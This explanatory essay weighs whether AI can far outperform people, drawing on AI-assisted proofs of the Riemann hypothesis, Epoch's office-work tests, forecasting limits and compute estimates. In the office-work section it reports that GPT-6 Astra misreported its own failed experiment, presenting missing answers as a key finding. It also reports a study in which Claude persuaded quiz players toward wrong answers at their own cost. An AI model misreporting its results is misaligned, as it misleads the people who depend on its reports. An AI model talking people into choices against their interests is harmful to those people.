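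Mathematicians had tried for decades to prove that at least a certain share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, where the Riemann hypothesis places all of them. Brian Conrey proved in 1989 that at least 40% do, and by 2020 others had raised the figure to about 41.6%. Then a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the whole hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the attempt it raised the share to 67.2%, a gain of more than 25 percentage points, compared with less than two in the three decades after Conrey's result.

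On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory.

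On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written by hand in the ordinary way. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

It isn't clear how much of the proof to credit to Claude. Torres describes months of repeated work in which an expert guided it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and chose the direction of the search, but says Claude supplied a key idea near the end. So the proof is evidence about a mathematician and a machine working together. But it involved more work than any person could do. Alpöge said the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which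 would take someone writing ten pages a day about 68 years.

Other results needed less guidance. In October OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. A month earlier, its internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Here too there was human work to build on. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a way in which some simpler fluid equations might break down inside a cylinder, according to Quanta Magazine. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous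 problem*.

Four days after the Riemann proof, OpenAI released an answer to an old question about linear programming, the problem of making the best use of limited resources when the goal and all the limits are simple sums, as when an airline assigns planes to routes. Since 1979 people had known methods guaranteed to be reasonably fast, but the number of steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. AI found a "strongly polynomial" method, which is an efficient one whose count of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on the number of digits. Sophie Huiberts, who works on linear programming methods, calls finding such a method one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

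This result bears on the objection that some problems are too hard for any amount of intelligence to help much. Some are, but people had worked on linear programming for about eighty years without finding a method of this kind because they lacked the necessary knowledge. When human progress on a task stalls, it may look as though no further progress is possible even when it is.

The result in physics is less informative. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at a cost of less than three dollars each. This saves a lot of time and money, but a test made of problems that experts can already solve can't measure how far a model is above them. The best hint that it is above them is that several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right,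 because the people who wrote the solutions had made mistakes.

### Failing at office work

The same generation of models does much worse at more ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when Epoch tested newer models in November, but that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task.

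A score of 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the job is done. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. An employee who did this would have to rerun the experiment, however well the rest of the report met the criteria.

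Most work has to be right in every important respect at once. A model with an independent 82% chance of meeting each of ten criteria will meet all ten about 14% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives figures of a similar size from a test that counts only whole projects. Human judges compared AI systems' work on freelance jobs, such as architecture and video editing, with a paid professional's. The best system at the test's launch did as well as the professional on 2.5% of the projects, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

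A machine can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail at a day's office work, mostly because a computer can check proofs. Lean accepts or rejects every step, so a model can fail thousands of times and keep only what works, both in training and on the problem itself. No program can reliably tell whether a chart is clear or a research question is worth asking, so on work like this the model gets less useful practice and can't be sure which attempts to discard. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans, and a model with that preference can't improve a weak report by writing a hundred versions and keeping the best.

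Mathematicians announce the problems that AI has solved, which may be a small share of those it has tried, while Epoch reports the average over all its tasks.

AI abilities are uneven even within technical work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch's index of benchmark scores but got 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), as quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This unevenness makes it hard to place an AI system on a single line from the mouse to Einstein, because its different abilities would put it at different points.

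AI performance below the level of a good employee is not evidence of a ceiling at the human level, because it doesn't show how much room there is above that level. Hong and colleagues also had to remove a basic chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

### Where chance sets the limit

Results in chess and mathematics do not depend on chance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that relatively few real tasks are like chess, where human limitations are so severe that a machine can far outperform people. They think people are already close to the limit in many other tasks, because most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the world and cannot be reduced.

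In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams and have simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

The forecasting claim has a precise form. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

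*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

A forecaster can reduce only the second part. For an event with a true probability of 90%, the best possible average score is 0.09. A forecaster who says 80% will average 0.10, so knowing the true probability would lower that score by only a tenth.

The "true" probability of an event depends on what the forecaster could know. A company's bankruptcy next month may seem as likely as not to its customers but nearly certain to its accountant. A machine that reads every court filing and local newspaper faces less uncertainty than a person who reads a few of them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a limit exists, but nobody has measured where it is, and Sotala's earlier caution that a limit on prediction doesn't imply humans are near it still applies.

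The Forecasting Research Institute continuously compares people and models in a test called ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. In October 2025 its superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute extended the models' progress in a straight line and projected that they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

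Matching the superforecasters would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow for AI that forecasts about as well as trained people. The test is whether models keep improving after that. Chess programs did not slow down when they passed the best human. If the models' forecasting scores level off soon after they match the superforecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about forecasting.

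The evidence on persuasion is a little less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran a quiz that paid players for correct answers. A persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk each player into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Players went along with the model about 68% of the time and with the human persuaders about 60%, although the humans could also earn money by succeeding. Players who accepted a wrong answer lost money, so this comes fairly close to persuading people against their own interests. But the sums were small, and the humans were not the trained persuaders Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. On the other hand, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a weak model by the standards of 2026.

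Even if a machine can be only slightly better than people at each decision, the advantage can add up over many decisions. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 99.9% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets. A machine that could forecast prices or elections only slightly better than people might gain a lot if it could act on enough forecasts.

### Room for better software and hardware

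Researchers at Forethought estimate how much further AI's inputs could grow, regardless of the task. They measure this growth in effective compute, which treats better software as if it were extra hardware. For example, a new training method that gets the same result with half the computing doubles effective compute.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill estimate that better software, better chips and more chips could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. The number of chips ultimately depends on energy. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 170,000 terawatts, nearly 50,000 times as much, and the Sun gives off about two billion times more than that. Energy alone could therefore supply roughly 14 orders of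 magnitude, though the last nine would require collecting power on a scale far beyond anything people have built.

Software matters more for the near future because improving it doesn't require building factories. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that software could improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude once AI can do all the work of AI research.

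The brain learns much more efficiently than the AI models of 2025, which is a good reason to think that AI has a lot of room to improve. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in the first 30 years of life. The largest training runs of 2025 used several hundred times as many, and the models learned from far more text than anyone could read. Nothing suggests that the brain's way of learning is the best possible. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's efficiency, because the 10^24 leaves out what evolution built into the brain before birth.

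Davidson and Houlden don't expect software to cover this distance all at once. They estimate a 60% chance that AI research done by AI would fit more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

All these figures describe inputs. Thorstad's point about transistor counts suggests that ten orders of magnitude more effective compute does not necessarily make a system ten orders of magnitude better at anything.

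Forethought's researchers could therefore be right about the inputs while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about elections. No amount of computing would help a machine predict a fair coin toss. Extra computing helps most when there is something to find, such as a proof or a faster algorithm, and a way to recognise it. Much valuable work involves both search and chance. Finding a molecule that blocks a particular protein is largely a search, but which of two similar patients will suffer a side effect may depend partly on chance.
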